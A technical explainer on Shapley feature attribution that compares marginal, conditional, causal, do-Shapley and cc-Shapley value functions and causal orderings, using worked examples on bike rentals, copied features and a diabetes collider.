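# Shapley feature attribution under a causal or temporal order: how credit reaches root causes and when it is unfaithful

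## Background: what a Shapley attribution computes and what it can be faithful to

Shapley attribution divides a model's prediction among its inputs. Lloyd Shapley devised the underlying rule in the early 1950s for cooperative games, in which players split what they earn together. In machine learning, the players are the inputs and the earnings are the model's output. *shapr* (Jullum, Olsen and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the software package of that name, dates the rule's first use on model predictions to 2010 and its popularity to a 2017 paper by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee.

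A Shapley attribution explains the output of a fitted model, a function f whose parameters are fixed after training. The model takes a row of features, such as a loan applicant's income, age and number of open accounts, and returns a number, such as the probability of default. For one row x, the attribution gives each feature i a credit φ(i), which is positive if the feature raised the output and negative if it lowered it. The credits sum to the difference between f(x) and the average output over the data.

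That is a local attribution because it concerns one prediction, whereas a global attribution describes the model over a whole dataset. Averaging the local credits does not produce a global attribution, because they are deviations from an average and cancel out. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, average the credit toward each case's true class, which divides a version of the model's accuracy among the features. van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, apply Shapley's rule to a performance measure such as R², the share of the outcome's variance that the model explains.

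### The value function and the average over orderings

Crediting a feature requires some notion of what the model would output without it, but a model normally needs all its inputs. The value function v(S) is therefore defined as the model's expected output when only the features in the set S are known. It equals f(x) when every feature is known and the average output when none are. Value functions differ in how they fill in the absent features. The marginal value function draws them from their overall distribution and ignores the known features, while the conditional value function draws them from their distribution given the known features. The two agree if the features are independent. Otherwise they generally differ, and so do the credits.

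Shapley's rule adds the features one at a time in some order. A feature's marginal contribution is the change in v at the moment it joins, and the Shapley value averages that change over all n! orderings of the n features:

φ(i) = (1/n!) × Σ over all orderings of [ v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) ]

Here P is the set of features that come before i in the ordering. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, called the result a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Many orderings share the same P, so the sum can also run over sets:

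φ(i) = Σ over sets S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S precede i in a random ordering.

With two features there are only two orderings, and the formula shrinks to

φ(1) = ½ [ v({1}) − v(∅) ] + ½ [ v({1,2}) − v({2}) ]

Suppose a model predicts a city's daily bike rentals from the season and the temperature, and its average prediction is 100. On a particular summer day, the expected prediction is 130 given only the season, 150 given only the temperature, and 160 given both. Shapley attribution divides the 60 rentals above the average as follows.

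| Ordering | Season | Temperature | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Season first | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Temperature first | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 20 | 40 | 60 |

Season alone explains 30 and temperature alone explains 50, but together they explain only 60, which is 20 less than the sum. Features that overlap like this are redundant. Whichever comes first gets credit for the overlap of 20, so averaging over the two orders gives each feature half of it. Two features are synergistic when they explain more together than the sum of what each explains alone, and the logical function XOR is the extreme case. The surplus then goes to whichever feature comes last.

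### The four axioms

Shapley proved that this average is the only rule that meets four requirements. Efficiency requires the credits to sum to f(x) minus the average output. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes et al., 2020) notes that this holds within every ordering, since each step starts where the previous one ended and the intermediate terms cancel. Linearity requires that if a model is a weighted sum of two other models, its credits are the same weighted sum of theirs. The null-feature axiom gives zero credit to a feature that never changes v, whichever set it joins. Symmetry gives equal credit to two features that add the same amount to every set containing neither. Some sources list three axioms; the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*, for example, includes the null-feature condition in efficiency.

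A sketch of the proof shows where the equal split comes from. Take a game whose value is 1 once every member of a group T is known, and 0 otherwise. Features outside T never change the value, so they get no credit. The members of T are interchangeable, so each gets 1/|T|. Every value function, measured from its starting level v(∅), is a weighted sum of such games, so by linearity its attributions are the same weighted sum of the games' attributions. The weight on T is its dividend m(T), the part of the value that appears only when all features in T are known together. In the bike example, the dividends are 30 for season, 50 for temperature and −20 for the pair. Splitting the −20 evenly recovers the attributions of 20 for season and 40 for temperature.

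The axioms constrain the credits given the value function v, but not given the model f. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) build a model that squares a feature y and ignores a second feature x. In nearly all their data, x = 1 and y is equally often 1 or 2, but in a very rare case x = y = 5. The output for that case is 25, against an average of about 2.5. Under the conditional value function, knowing x = 5 identifies the case just as well as knowing y = 5, so x receives half of the 22.5 difference. This violates no axiom, because x does change v, but a reader who takes the null-feature axiom as a guarantee about the model will wrongly conclude that the model uses x.

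### Causal graphs, observing and intervening

Whether x should get any credit in such a case depends partly on how the features relate to one another outside the model. A causal graph records these relations, with a point for each variable and an arrow for each direct influence. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives the standard definition of the causal model behind such a graph: each variable is a function of its parents (the variables with arrows into it) and its own noise term, which accounts for whatever the parents don't determine. The arrows never form a loop. A variable is an ancestor of every variable that can be reached from it by following arrows, and those variables are its descendants.

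Season, temperature and bike rentals form a chain when season affects temperature, which affects rentals. In a fork, arrows run from one variable to two others, as when season drives both temperature and hotel bookings. Temperature and bookings move together because season is their common cause, although neither causes the other. The common cause is often unmeasured. Heskes and colleagues give the example of a genetic predisposition that may cause both obesity and sleep apnoea. A collider is a variable that two arrows point into.

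The direction of the arrows in a causal graph matters because observing a value differs from setting it. Seeing that a day is warm makes summer more likely, but heating the city artificially would not change the season. Judea Pearl writes setting X to x as do(X = x). This operation replaces X's usual mechanism with a fixed value, which deletes the arrows into X and keeps the arrows out of it, so setting the season would still shift the temperature. For attribution, the causal value function draws the absent features from the distribution they would have if someone had set the known features to their values.

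### The copied feature

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a minimal example that recurs in most of the later disputes. Two binary features, X1 and X2, each equal 1 with probability ½ and always match. The model returns X1. For a row where both are 1, the output exceeds the average by ½. Under the marginal value function, fixing X2 alone leaves the expected output at ½, so X1 gets the whole ½ and X2 gets nothing. Under the conditional value function, knowing either feature reveals the other, so the expected output is 1 whenever at least one is known, and by symmetry each feature gets ¼.

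We now also assume that X1 causes X2 and that X2 is an exact copy of X1. A second model uses X2 instead of X1. The credits are as follows, with X1 first and X2 second.

| Value function and orderings | Model reads X1 | Model reads X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal, both orderings | ½, 0 | 0, ½ |
| Conditional, both orderings | ¼, ¼ | ¼, ¼ |
| Conditional, X1 always first | ½, 0 | ½, 0 |

An analyst looking for the root cause, here meaning the upstream feature X1 and not a noise term, may want X1 to have all the credit in both columns, which is not the case in either of the first two rows. Frye and colleagues use this situation to argue that symmetry is too strict, because if one feature is known to be the deterministic ancestor of another, it is reasonable to give the ancestor all the credit. Their asymmetric Shapley value (ASV) drops symmetry and averages over a chosen distribution of orderings,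 and *Beyond Shapley* (Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola, 2026) uses a causal graph to choose that distribution. The order cannot be determined from the data in this example, because the data would look the same if X2 caused X1. The last row of the table is therefore only as reliable as the analyst's claim about which feature came first.

The same problem arises in real data, though less cleanly. Van de Wiel and colleagues predict relapse-free survival in 845 patients with colorectal cancer from gene expression, tumour stage, age, gender and tumour site. Clinical researchers often judge genes by how much they improve a model that already includes the clinical variables, which is often disappointingly little. But if the genes act partly through tumour stage, a model that includes stage already captures much of their effect. Putting genes before stage in the ordering credits that shared effect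 to the genes. This assumes that genes affect stage and not the reverse, which is plausible for many genomic changes but not certain.

### Two things an attribution can be faithful to

In the right-hand column of that table, the ordered attribution gives all the credit to a feature the model never reads. Whether that is an error depends on what the attribution is meant to describe. An attribution is faithful to the model if it reflects how the fitted function uses its inputs. It is faithful to the data-generating process if it reflects how the features influence one another and the outcome. When the model reads the copy, "0, ½" correctly describes the function but doesn't show where the copy got its value. The attribution "½, 0" identifies that source but misdescribes which input the function uses.

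In the literature on evaluating explanations, faithfulness mostly means faithfulness to the model. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines it as the extent to which an explanation accurately reflects the model's behaviour for a particular input, and shows that even this narrower definition leaves a choice between criteria. Two of the criteria it compares are sufficiency, which measures whether the features identified as important preserve the prediction on their own, and comprehensiveness, which measures whether deleting those features lowers it. If a model outputs 1 whenever either of two copies of a feature is 1, and both are 1, an explanation that identifies only one copy as important scores perfectly on sufficiency but fails on comprehensiveness, because the remaining copy keeps the output at 1.

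In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) ran one test of faithfulness to the model and another of faithfulness to the data. For the first, they trained a logistic regression on peer-to-peer loans to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by credit, and set the features to their means one at a time in that order. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster under the marginal ranking than under the conditional one. This result is nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's marginal credit is its coefficient times its distance from its mean, and setting the feature to its mean removes exactly that amount from the log odds.

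Their data-side test is more informative. They took real gene-expression measurements from leukaemia patients, picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random as the true causes, and simulated a drug response as the sum of those genes plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso, a regression that keeps only a few features. Ranking genes by conditional credit recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal credit, because the Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and conditional credit spreads back over the others. When they replaced the Lasso with an elastic net, which shares weight among correlated genes, some of that spreading happened in the fit itself, so part of the gap came from the choice of regression. They use "true to the data" to mean reflecting correlations, which is weaker than reflecting causes.

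An attribution can describe a model correctly and still be wrong about what causes the outcome, as an example from Martin and Haufe shows. A blood glucose reading equals 85, plus 0.4 times the carbohydrates eaten at breakfast, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. Diabetes affects 15% of patients, and breakfast has no effect on it. Glucose is a collider because it depends on both breakfast and diabetes. If the reading is 129 and carbohydrate intake is 60, the probability of diabetes is 15%. With an intake of 110 it is practically zero, since breakfast explains the reading without diabetes, and with an intake of 10 it is above 99%. At a given glucose reading, an accurate model must therefore lower its estimate as carbohydrate intake rises. A negative credit for a large breakfast describes that model correctly, but it would be false as a claim that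 large breakfasts protect people from diabetes.

None of this is visible in the sum of the credits. Every row of the copied-feature table adds up to ½, including the rows that contradict each other. Efficiency follows from how the method is built, whatever the model or the data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) makes the same point about such axioms in general, which are theorems about a method and not findings about a dataset.

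The first step is therefore to decide whether to ask how the function uses its inputs or where upstream the deviation in its output began. That decision guides the choice of value function, and then the choice between using all orderings and using only those that place causes before their effects. The next step is computation, which Jullum and colleagues split into estimating v(S) for the relevant sets and combining the estimates into credits. The last step is a check that fits the question. Changing inputs and observing f can test a claim about the model, but a claim about the world needs causal evidence from outside the model.

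## Choosing what replaces a feature that is left out

The table below gives formulas for the three value functions. Here x_S denotes the values of the known features, and X_R denotes the remaining features, which are still random.

| Value function | v(S) | Distribution of the absent features |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | E[ f(x_S, X_R) ] | P(X_R) |
| Conditional | E[ f(x_S, X_R) given X_S = x_S ] | P(X_R given X_S = x_S) |
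| Causal | E[ f(x_S, X_R) given do(X_S = x_S) ] | P(X_R given do(X_S = x_S)) |

*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a model that predicts an employee's salary from age, education and seniority. Suppose we know only that the employee has a doctorate. The marginal value function draws age and seniority from the whole workforce. The conditional one draws both from employees with doctorates, who may well be older than average. The causal one adjusts seniority for the doctorate, because education affects seniority, but still draws age from the whole workforce, because awarding someone a degree does not change their age.

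If the causal graph has no hidden common causes, there is a simple recipe for the causal draw. Go through the absent features from causes to effects and draw each one given its parents, using the known value wherever a parent belongs to S:

P(X_R given do(X_S = x_S)) = Π over j in R of P(X_j given its parents)

Information therefore flows only downstream. Under the conditional value function it also flows upstream, from known effects back to their absent causes.

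Names in the literature can be misleading, so it is safer to identify a value function by its formula. Many papers call the marginal value function "interventional", for reasons given below, and Heskes and colleagues chose the word "causal" partly because "interventional" was already taken.

### One model under all three

An example from Heskes and colleagues, with numbers added, isolates the disagreement. Two features have mean zero, and the expected value of X2 given x1 is 0.5·x1. The model is f = 2·x2, so it ignores X1. For the row x1 = x2 = 1, the output is 2 and the average output is 0, so a total credit of 2 must be divided between the two features.

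Three of the four values of v are the same whichever value function one picks: v(∅) = 0, v({2}) = 2 and v({1,2}) = 2. Everything depends on v({1}), the expected output when only X1 is known. Averaging over both orderings gives

φ(1) = ½ [ v({1}) − 0 ] + ½ [ 2 − 2 ] = ½ v({1})

φ(2) = ½ [ 2 − 0 ] + ½ [ 2 − v({1}) ] = 2 − ½ v({1})

Under the marginal value function, X2 keeps its mean of zero, so v({1}) = 0. Under the conditional one, X2 has an expected value of 0.5, so v({1}) = 1. Under the causal one, v({1}) depends on why the features are correlated. Setting X1 changes X2 if X1 causes X2, but not if X2 causes X1 or if a hidden variable causes both.

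| Value function | v({1}) | Credit to X1 | Credit to X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Conditional | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Causal, X1 causes X2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Causal, X2 causes X1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Causal, hidden common cause | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The conditional version gives X1 a quarter of the credit even though the model never uses it, and it does so in all three causal situations, because it depends only on the joint distribution of the features. (These are symmetric credits; a fixed order changes them again.)

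The same thing happens with real data. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality for 25,535 people in a US health survey, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They then computed credits for those four features and for body mass index, which the model had never seen. Body mass index received zero marginal credit but nonzero conditional credit, because it is correlated with features the model does use, and the conditional credits of the other features shrank as a result. Chen and colleagues suggest that conditional credit could help someone who has removed a sensitive attribute from a model check whether the model still depends on it indirectly through the remaining features.

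### The argument for overwriting inputs

The 2017 paper that made Shapley attribution popular defined its value function using the conditional distribution of the left-out features given the others. Because that distribution is hard to estimate, the paper's software used the marginal distribution as an approximation, and other researchers tried to improve the approximation. Janzing and colleagues argued that the definition itself was wrong and that the value function should use the marginal distribution.

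Their argument separates the features of an object in the world from the inputs of a program. An applicant's income is a fact about the applicant. The number in the income field is a value in a computer, and anyone with access can overwrite it. In the causal graph of the program, arrows run from each real feature to its input field and from all the input fields to the output, but no arrow connects one input field to another. Overwriting the income field cuts its link to the applicant's real income and leaves the other fields as they were. Their joint distribution therefore stays the same, and

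E[ output given do(inputs in S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

The right-hand side is the marginal value function, which is why that function is called "interventional". The derivation requires no knowledge of how income, age and debt affect one another in the real world. The marginal value function guarantees zero credit for any input the model does not depend on, which the null-feature axiom alone does not guarantee.

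The conclusion follows from that graph by standard causal reasoning, and later critics haven't found an error in it. They object to the choice of graph, or to the results of evaluating a function on rows that could not exist.

### Impossible rows

Drawing absent features independently of the known ones can produce a person who has never married but whose relationship status is "husband". Frye and colleagues give this example from US census data as their reason for using the conditional value function throughout their work on ordering. The model will return a number for such a row, but nothing in its training ensures that the number is sensible. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022), which looks for a middle way between the two positions, gives the example of a classifier that tends to label any picture with many blacked-out pixels "dog".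 If the attribution method blacks out pixels to represent their absence, the explanation for a picture of a dog will partly reflect this tendency.

Two models can also agree on every row that occurs and still receive different marginal credits. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) explain how in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. If sex can be computed from the other features, one can substitute that computation for the sex input. The new model no longer uses the sex input but makes the same predictions for real people. To test a version of this, they trained a neural network to predict from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty on its dependence on sex. The tuned network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data. Its marginal credit for sex, averaged over the dataset, fell to zero, while the conditional credits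 were nearly the same for both networks.

The tuned network no longer responds to sex, so zero is the correct marginal credit for that input. An auditor still shouldn't rely on marginal credit, because someone could tune it to zero to hide a model's effect on women's and men's chances. Two models that treat 98.5% of people identically will have much the same effect on those chances.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues also tested both kinds of explanation on data where the right answer was known. They generated datasets of 10,000 rows with 20 features, each a noisy reading of the row's hidden value, 0 or 1. In the 1% of rows that were outliers, the first five features were centred on the opposite value. An isolation forest, a standard outlier detector, found all the outliers, and a correct explanation should have given the five largest credits to the five deviant features. Marginal explanations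 failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and for two-thirds at the highest. Conditional explanations failed far less often. Marginal explanations did worse because splicing half of a row of zeros onto half of a row of ones produces an outlier, so the calculation kept comparing the real outliers with artificial ones.

This is strong evidence about outlier detection, where asking which features break the usual pattern is already a question about the data. The setting also favours the conditional method, because the true conditional distributions were available. With real data, analysts have to estimate them, and estimation errors affect the credits.

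If the model is perfect, so that f(x) equals the true probability of the label given all the features, then the conditional value function v(S) equals the true probability given only the features in S. The credits then describe how well each feature predicts the label. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues tested this on survey data, predicting LSD use from the use of ten other drugs. They trained a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten features and split the accuracy among the features using Shapley's rule. The result matched the conditional credits of a single forest trained on all ten. A conditional credit therefore roughly measures the information a feature carries about the label, so a good proxy receives credit even if the model doesn't use it.

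In 2020, Chen and colleagues responded to a suggestion that having two rival value functions was a fatal problem for Shapley attribution. They argued that each is right for some applications, depending on whether the attribution should be "true to the model" or "true to the data". This distinction is still used, but it ignores the direction of the arrows between features. In the f = 2·x2 example, each option gives the same credits whether X1 causes X2 or X2 causes X1.

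Users don't always prefer the versions that produce realistic rows. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts compared several versions and rated as clearest the one that draws each absent feature separately from its own distribution. That version produces more impossible rows because it breaks the correlations among the absent features, which the ordinary marginal version keeps. The ratings don't show that its attributions are correct, but they suggest that people find an explanation of a function easier to follow than one of a complicated distribution.

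### Effects that pass through other features

Heskes and colleagues reject the marginal argument's separation between real-world features and model inputs. People who ask why a model predicted many bike rentals usually have the real season and temperature in mind, and season affects temperature. Marginal credit can only reflect a feature's direct effect on the output, so a genetic marker that influences a disease prediction entirely through later measurements would get none.

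Their causal Shapley values average over all orderings with the causal value function. Each contribution splits into two parts. Suppose the features in P are already set when feature i joins, and R contains the features still absent. The direct effect is the change in expected output when x_i replaces the random X_i in the function while the distribution of X_R stays as it was:

direct = E[ f(x_P, x_i, X_R) given do(x_P) ] − E[ f(x_P, X_i, X_R) given do(x_P) ]

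The indirect effect is the further change when the features in R respond to the new value of i:

indirect = E[ f(x_P, x_i, X_R) given do(x_P, x_i) ] − E[ f(x_P, x_i, X_R) given do(x_P) ]

In the f = 2·x2 example with X1 causing X2, X1's credit of 0.5 is entirely indirect because the function doesn't contain x1, while X2's credit of 1.5 is entirely direct. The conditional value function gives the same credits in this case. If X2 causes X1 instead, it still assigns X1 an indirect effect of 0.5, even though X1 has no indirect effect.

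The paper illustrates the practical difference with two days in Washington in 2012. On 10 October and 3 December the temperature was about 13°C, and a model fitted to the city's bike-sharing data predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Both the temperature and the predicted number of rentals were low for October but high for December. Marginal credits explained the two predictions in nearly the same way, almost entirely by temperature. Causal Shapley values divided the credit between season and temperature, and did so differently for each day. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the reader wants the weather compared with the whole year or with what is normal for the time of year. The paper appeals to psychological research on how people judge what is normal, but it did not test the explanations on users.

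The method doesn't require a complete graph. The analyst puts the features into groups, orders the groups from causes to effects, and states for each group whether its members are correlated because of a hidden common cause or because they influence one another. Putting all the features into one group gives the marginal value function if they share a hidden common cause, and the conditional value function if they influence one another. Both older methods can therefore be read as rather extreme causal assumptions.

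Causal draws can still produce impossible rows. If relationship status is known to be "husband" and sex is absent, the causal value function draws sex from its overall distribution, because setting someone's relationship status would not change their sex. The model then scores women recorded as husbands, just as it does under the marginal value function. The causal version does fix the opposite case, where a known cause should shift its absent effects. Bucur (2025), a co-author of the method, recommends it when some causal information is available and the aim is to explain the process that generated the data.

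### Explaining the outcome itself: do-Shapley

Causal Shapley values still explain a model's output. Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, replace the output with the real outcome Y:

v(S) = E[ Y given do(X_S = x_S) ]

Applying Shapley's usual average to this value function gives the do-Shapley values. In the leading example, Y is whether customers stay with a video streaming company, and the features include discounts, sales calls and reported bugs. Nobody can run the process that produces Y on new inputs to see the result. If Y is instead the output of a model, the formula reduces to causal Shapley values.

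A do-Shapley value is the average effect of setting a feature to its observed value, taken over situations in which other features have already been set. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) gives the example interpretation that prescribing the steroid prednisone lowered a patient's reported pain by two points. A feature with no directed path to the outcome Y gets zero, however well it predicts Y. The values add up to the expected outcome with all features set, minus the average outcome. They do not add up to this patient's actual outcome, and the contribution of unmeasured influences remains unexplained.

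Jung and colleagues prove that no other measure meets their four requirements. Three are causal counterparts of the efficiency, null-feature and symmetry axioms. The fourth requires the summed credits of any set of features to approximate, by weighted least squares, the effect of setting the whole set.

Without experiments, the values can be computed only if they are identifiable, meaning that the causal graph and the distribution of the observed data together determine them. Hidden common causes are the usual obstacle. Suppose the streaming company offers discounts to customers who seem about to leave, but doesn't record which customers seemed that way. Discounts will then be associated with departures even if they persuade some customers to stay, and no amount of such data can separate the effect of the discount from that of the intention to leave. Jung and colleagues show that the values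 are identifiable if no variable is linked to one of its direct effects by a chain of hidden common causes.

With n features, there are 2^n sets whose effects must be identifiable, but Witter and colleagues prove that all of them are if and only if the n effects of setting a single feature are. For 20 features, an analyst needs 20 checks instead of 1,048,576 and can run them before fitting any model. The checks assume the graph is correct, so they will not detect a missing arrow or an unsuspected common cause.

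Parafita and colleagues also assume that every combination of values has a nonzero probability. The copied feature from the previous section violates this assumption, because v({2}) requires the outcome for rows with X1 = 0 and X2 = 1, and no such rows exist. A model would still return a number for such a row, but a real outcome can't be observed, so the problem of impossible rows becomes one of missing data.

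### When the target causes the features

Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, show when changing a model's inputs can identify the direct causes of an outcome without a known causal graph. They switch one binary feature from 0 to 1, hold the others at their observed values, and average the change in the prediction over the dataset. The average is nonzero for exactly the direct causes if four conditions hold: the model has learned the true probabilities, the independences in the data match those in the causal graph, no relevant variable is unobserved, and no feature is a consequence of the outcome.

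Medical tests routinely break the last condition, because a disease causes the readings that doctors use to detect it. The breakfast example of Martin and Haufe is of this kind. In symbols, its equation for the glucose reading is

G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + U

where C is the carbohydrate intake, Y marks diabetes (1 or 0) and U is the noise. From this they derive the probability of diabetes given both measurements, which is σ(0.4·(G − 0.4·C − 109)), with σ the logistic function.

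The Shapley credit of C, computed from the best possible predictions, is

φ(C) = ½ [ E(Y given C) − E(Y) ] + ½ [ E(Y given C, G) − E(Y given G) ]

The first bracket is zero because breakfast is unrelated to who has diabetes. All the credit comes from the second bracket, where the glucose reading is already known. The reading is a collider, so conditioning on it creates an association between its two causes, breakfast and diabetes. At a reading of 129, the second bracket is the near-zero probability of diabetes after 110 grams of carbohydrates minus the 15% probability when the breakfast is unknown. The credit is half of this difference, or −0.075.

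To remove this effect, cc-Shapley (short for "causal context") treats the feature under study differently from the features that form its context. It observes the former and sets the latter:

I(j, S) = E[ Y given X_j, do(S) ] − E[ Y given do(S) ]

It then averages these terms with Shapley's usual weights. Setting the glucose reading to 129 means overwriting it, which cuts the arrows from breakfast and diabetes. The number no longer carries evidence about either, so learning the carbohydrate intake changes nothing, and C gets zero. For glucose the context is C. Nothing in the graph causes C, so setting it amounts to observing it, and the information about breakfast still helps in interpreting the reading. The formulas give these credits at a reading of 129:

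| Breakfast | Method | Carbohydrates | Glucose | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 g | Conditional | −0.075 | −0.075 | −0.15 |
| 110 g | cc-Shapley | 0 | −0.075 | −0.075 |
| 10 g | Conditional | +0.42 | +0.42 | +0.85 |
| 10 g | cc-Shapley | 0 | +0.42 | +0.42 |

The sum for the small breakfast reflects rounding. The conditional credits add up to the change in the probability of diabetes, but the cc-Shapley credits add up to only half of it. Martin and Haufe accept this loss of efficiency as a consequence of treating a feature and its context differently. Readers who expect the credits to sum to the prediction need a warning.

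Do-Shapley, another causal method, gives both features zero credit because neither breakfast nor the glucose reading causes diabetes. This is correct but doesn't help in judging how useful the reading is. Causal Shapley values for a fitted model still give negative credit to a large breakfast, which accurately describes the model but not the effect of breakfast on health.

In a second simulation, a high body mass index raises the risk of diabetes. Ordinary Shapley values gave high body mass index negative credit once the model included blood sugar measurements, and cc-Shapley restored the positive sign. Martin and Haufe also applied cc-Shapley to measurements of eight proteins, one of them the target, whose causal graph is known from earlier work. Ordinary Shapley values gave mixed or negative credit to high values of two of the other proteins. The cc-Shapley credits stayed closer to the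 simple association between each protein and the target. Nobody knows the right credits for real proteins, so that agreement is only suggestive.

Their appendix also examines asymmetric Shapley values. These handle the breakfast example well, because carbohydrates come before glucose in the causal order, so C joins first and gets E(Y given C) − E(Y) = 0. They do less well when a mediator M lies between X and Y. If X affects Y through M, X joins first and gets E(Y given X) − E(Y), which is generally not zero. If the arrows are reversed, Y affects M and M affects X. For example, an infection (Y) might raise an antibody level (M), which then changes the colour of a test strip (X). M now comes before X in the order, and X gets E(Y given X, M) − E(Y given M), which is zero because the strip's colour adds nothing once the antibody level is known. The strip may be an excellent test on its own and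 still get no credit. Under cc-Shapley it keeps some credit, because one of the averaged terms always considers the feature without any context.

Martin and Haufe call this behaviour inconsistent, and it is a problem for anyone who wants to know which measurements are informative about a disease. But an analyst who orders causes first has already chosen to give shared credit to upstream variables. The antibody level is upstream of the strip, so the method is supposed to give the strip zero credit. The example mostly shows that being upstream is a poor guide to importance when the target itself is at the top of the graph.

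### Choosing by question

The value function should follow from the question, and the question also determines how much causal knowledge the analyst must supply.

| Question | Method | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs does the function respond to? | Marginal | None about the world |
| How much does each feature reveal about the output? | Conditional | Joint distribution of the features |
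| How would the output change if the features changed in the world? | Causal | At least a partial causal order |
| How would the outcome itself change? | do-Shapley | Causal graph with identifiable effects |
| Which features are informative about a target that may have caused them? | cc-Shapley | Causal graph that includes the target |

Some common requests involve more than one of these questions. Chen and colleagues recommend marginal credits for a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change. But an applicant who takes a better-paid job may also move house, pay off debts and open new accounts. If the advice should account for those consequences, the third row of the table applies. The second row applies to an auditor who suspects that a model discriminates through proxies, because the marginal credit for sex can be zero even when predictions track sex closely.

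*Null importance* (2026) points out that the meaning of a zero credit depends on the value function. A feature the model ignores always has a marginal credit of zero, and a feature whose setting never changes the expected output always has a causal credit of zero. The converse is false in both cases, because a feature's contributions to different sets can cancel.

Sarpong and Commey ask authors to name the value function behind any Shapley attribution they publish. This is easy to forget because the software has a default. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of widely used tools such as TreeSHAP, which computes Shapley values for tree-based models, use the marginal value function by default. Anyone who keeps that setting gets an answer to the question in the first row, even if they meant to ask a different one.

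## Choosing the order and applying it

The symmetric Shapley value averages over every ordering of the features, including those that add temperature before season. The asymmetric Shapley value replaces the equal weights with a chosen probability w(π) for each ordering π:

φ(i) = Σ over orderings π of w(π) × [ v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) ]

As before, P is the set of features that come before i. If every ordering has weight 1/n!, the result is the symmetric Shapley value. Game theorists already called such averages "random-order values" or "quasivalues" when Frye and colleagues applied them to model explanations.

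The analyst first writes down which features are known to come before others, such as season before temperature. This ordering can come from time stamps, biology or expert judgement, and it needn't cover every feature. The analyst then lists the allowed orderings, weights them (usually equally) and averages each feature's marginal contributions across them.

Suppose the bike model from the background section also uses whether the day falls on a weekend, and now predicts 178 rentals for a summer day. The average is still 100. The expected prediction is 130 given the season, 112 given the weekend, 160 given season and temperature, and 145 given season and weekend. The only constraint is that season must come before temperature, which allows three of the six orderings.

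| Allowed ordering | Season | Temperature | Weekend | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Season, temperature, weekend | 30 | 30 | 18 | 78 |
| Season, weekend, temperature | 30 | 33 | 15 | 78 |
| Weekend, season, temperature | 33 | 33 | 12 | 78 |
| Average (ASV) | 31 | 32 | 15 | 78 |

The calculation never uses the expected prediction given temperature alone, or given temperature and weekend, because no allowed ordering begins with either set. The precedence can therefore change the weekend's credit too, even though it doesn't involve the weekend.

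### Distal and proximate orders

Frye and colleagues describe two ways to turn causal knowledge into an order. The distal approach gives equal weight to every ordering in which known causes come before their effects. The proximate approach does the same for orderings in which effects come before their known causes. If nothing is known about causes, both reduce to the symmetric Shapley value.

In the original two-feature bike example, the distal order gives season 30 and temperature 30, and the proximate order gives them 10 and 50.

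Under the distal order, season's 30 is the change in the expected prediction when we learn that it is summer, with temperature still varying as it does in summer. Temperature's 30 is then measured against other summer days. Under the proximate order, temperature's 50 is measured against the whole year, and season's 10 is what season adds once the temperature is known. Season can therefore be important even if it gets little credit under the proximate order, since its influence may run through temperature.

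For the two 13°C days in Washington, Heskes and colleagues found that distal credits weighted season very heavily, unlike the symmetric causal credits. They cite psychological theories in support of each approach. In one, people judge causes by considering several possible scenarios, which resembles averaging over all orderings. In another, people mostly credit or blame the first event in a chain of events over time. Heskes and colleagues suggest that a distal order may be preferable when the causal order follows from a clear order in time.

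### What the order leaves undecided

The model f = 2·x2 from the previous section shows how much still depends on the value function. There the expected value of X2 given x1 was 0.5·x1, so the row x1 = x2 = 1 has a conditional v({1}) of 1. With X1 first, the credits are

φ(1) = v({1}) − v(∅) = 1 − 0 = 1

φ(2) = v({1,2}) − v({1}) = 2 − 1 = 1

The symmetric credits were 0.5 for X1 and 1.5 for X2, so the order has doubled the credit of X1, which the model doesn't use. If X1 causes X2, this is the intended result, because X1 gets credit for its whole effect through X2.

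Now suppose X1 has no effect on X2 and a hidden variable causes both. The joint distribution hasn't changed, so putting X1 first still gives conditional credits of 1 and 1.

| Source of the correlation | Value function | Credits with X1 first |
|---|---|---|
| X1 causes X2 | Conditional | 1, 1 |
| X1 causes X2 | Causal | 1, 1 |
| Hidden common cause | Conditional | 1, 1 |
| Hidden common cause | Causal | 0, 2 |
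| Either | Marginal | 0, 2 |

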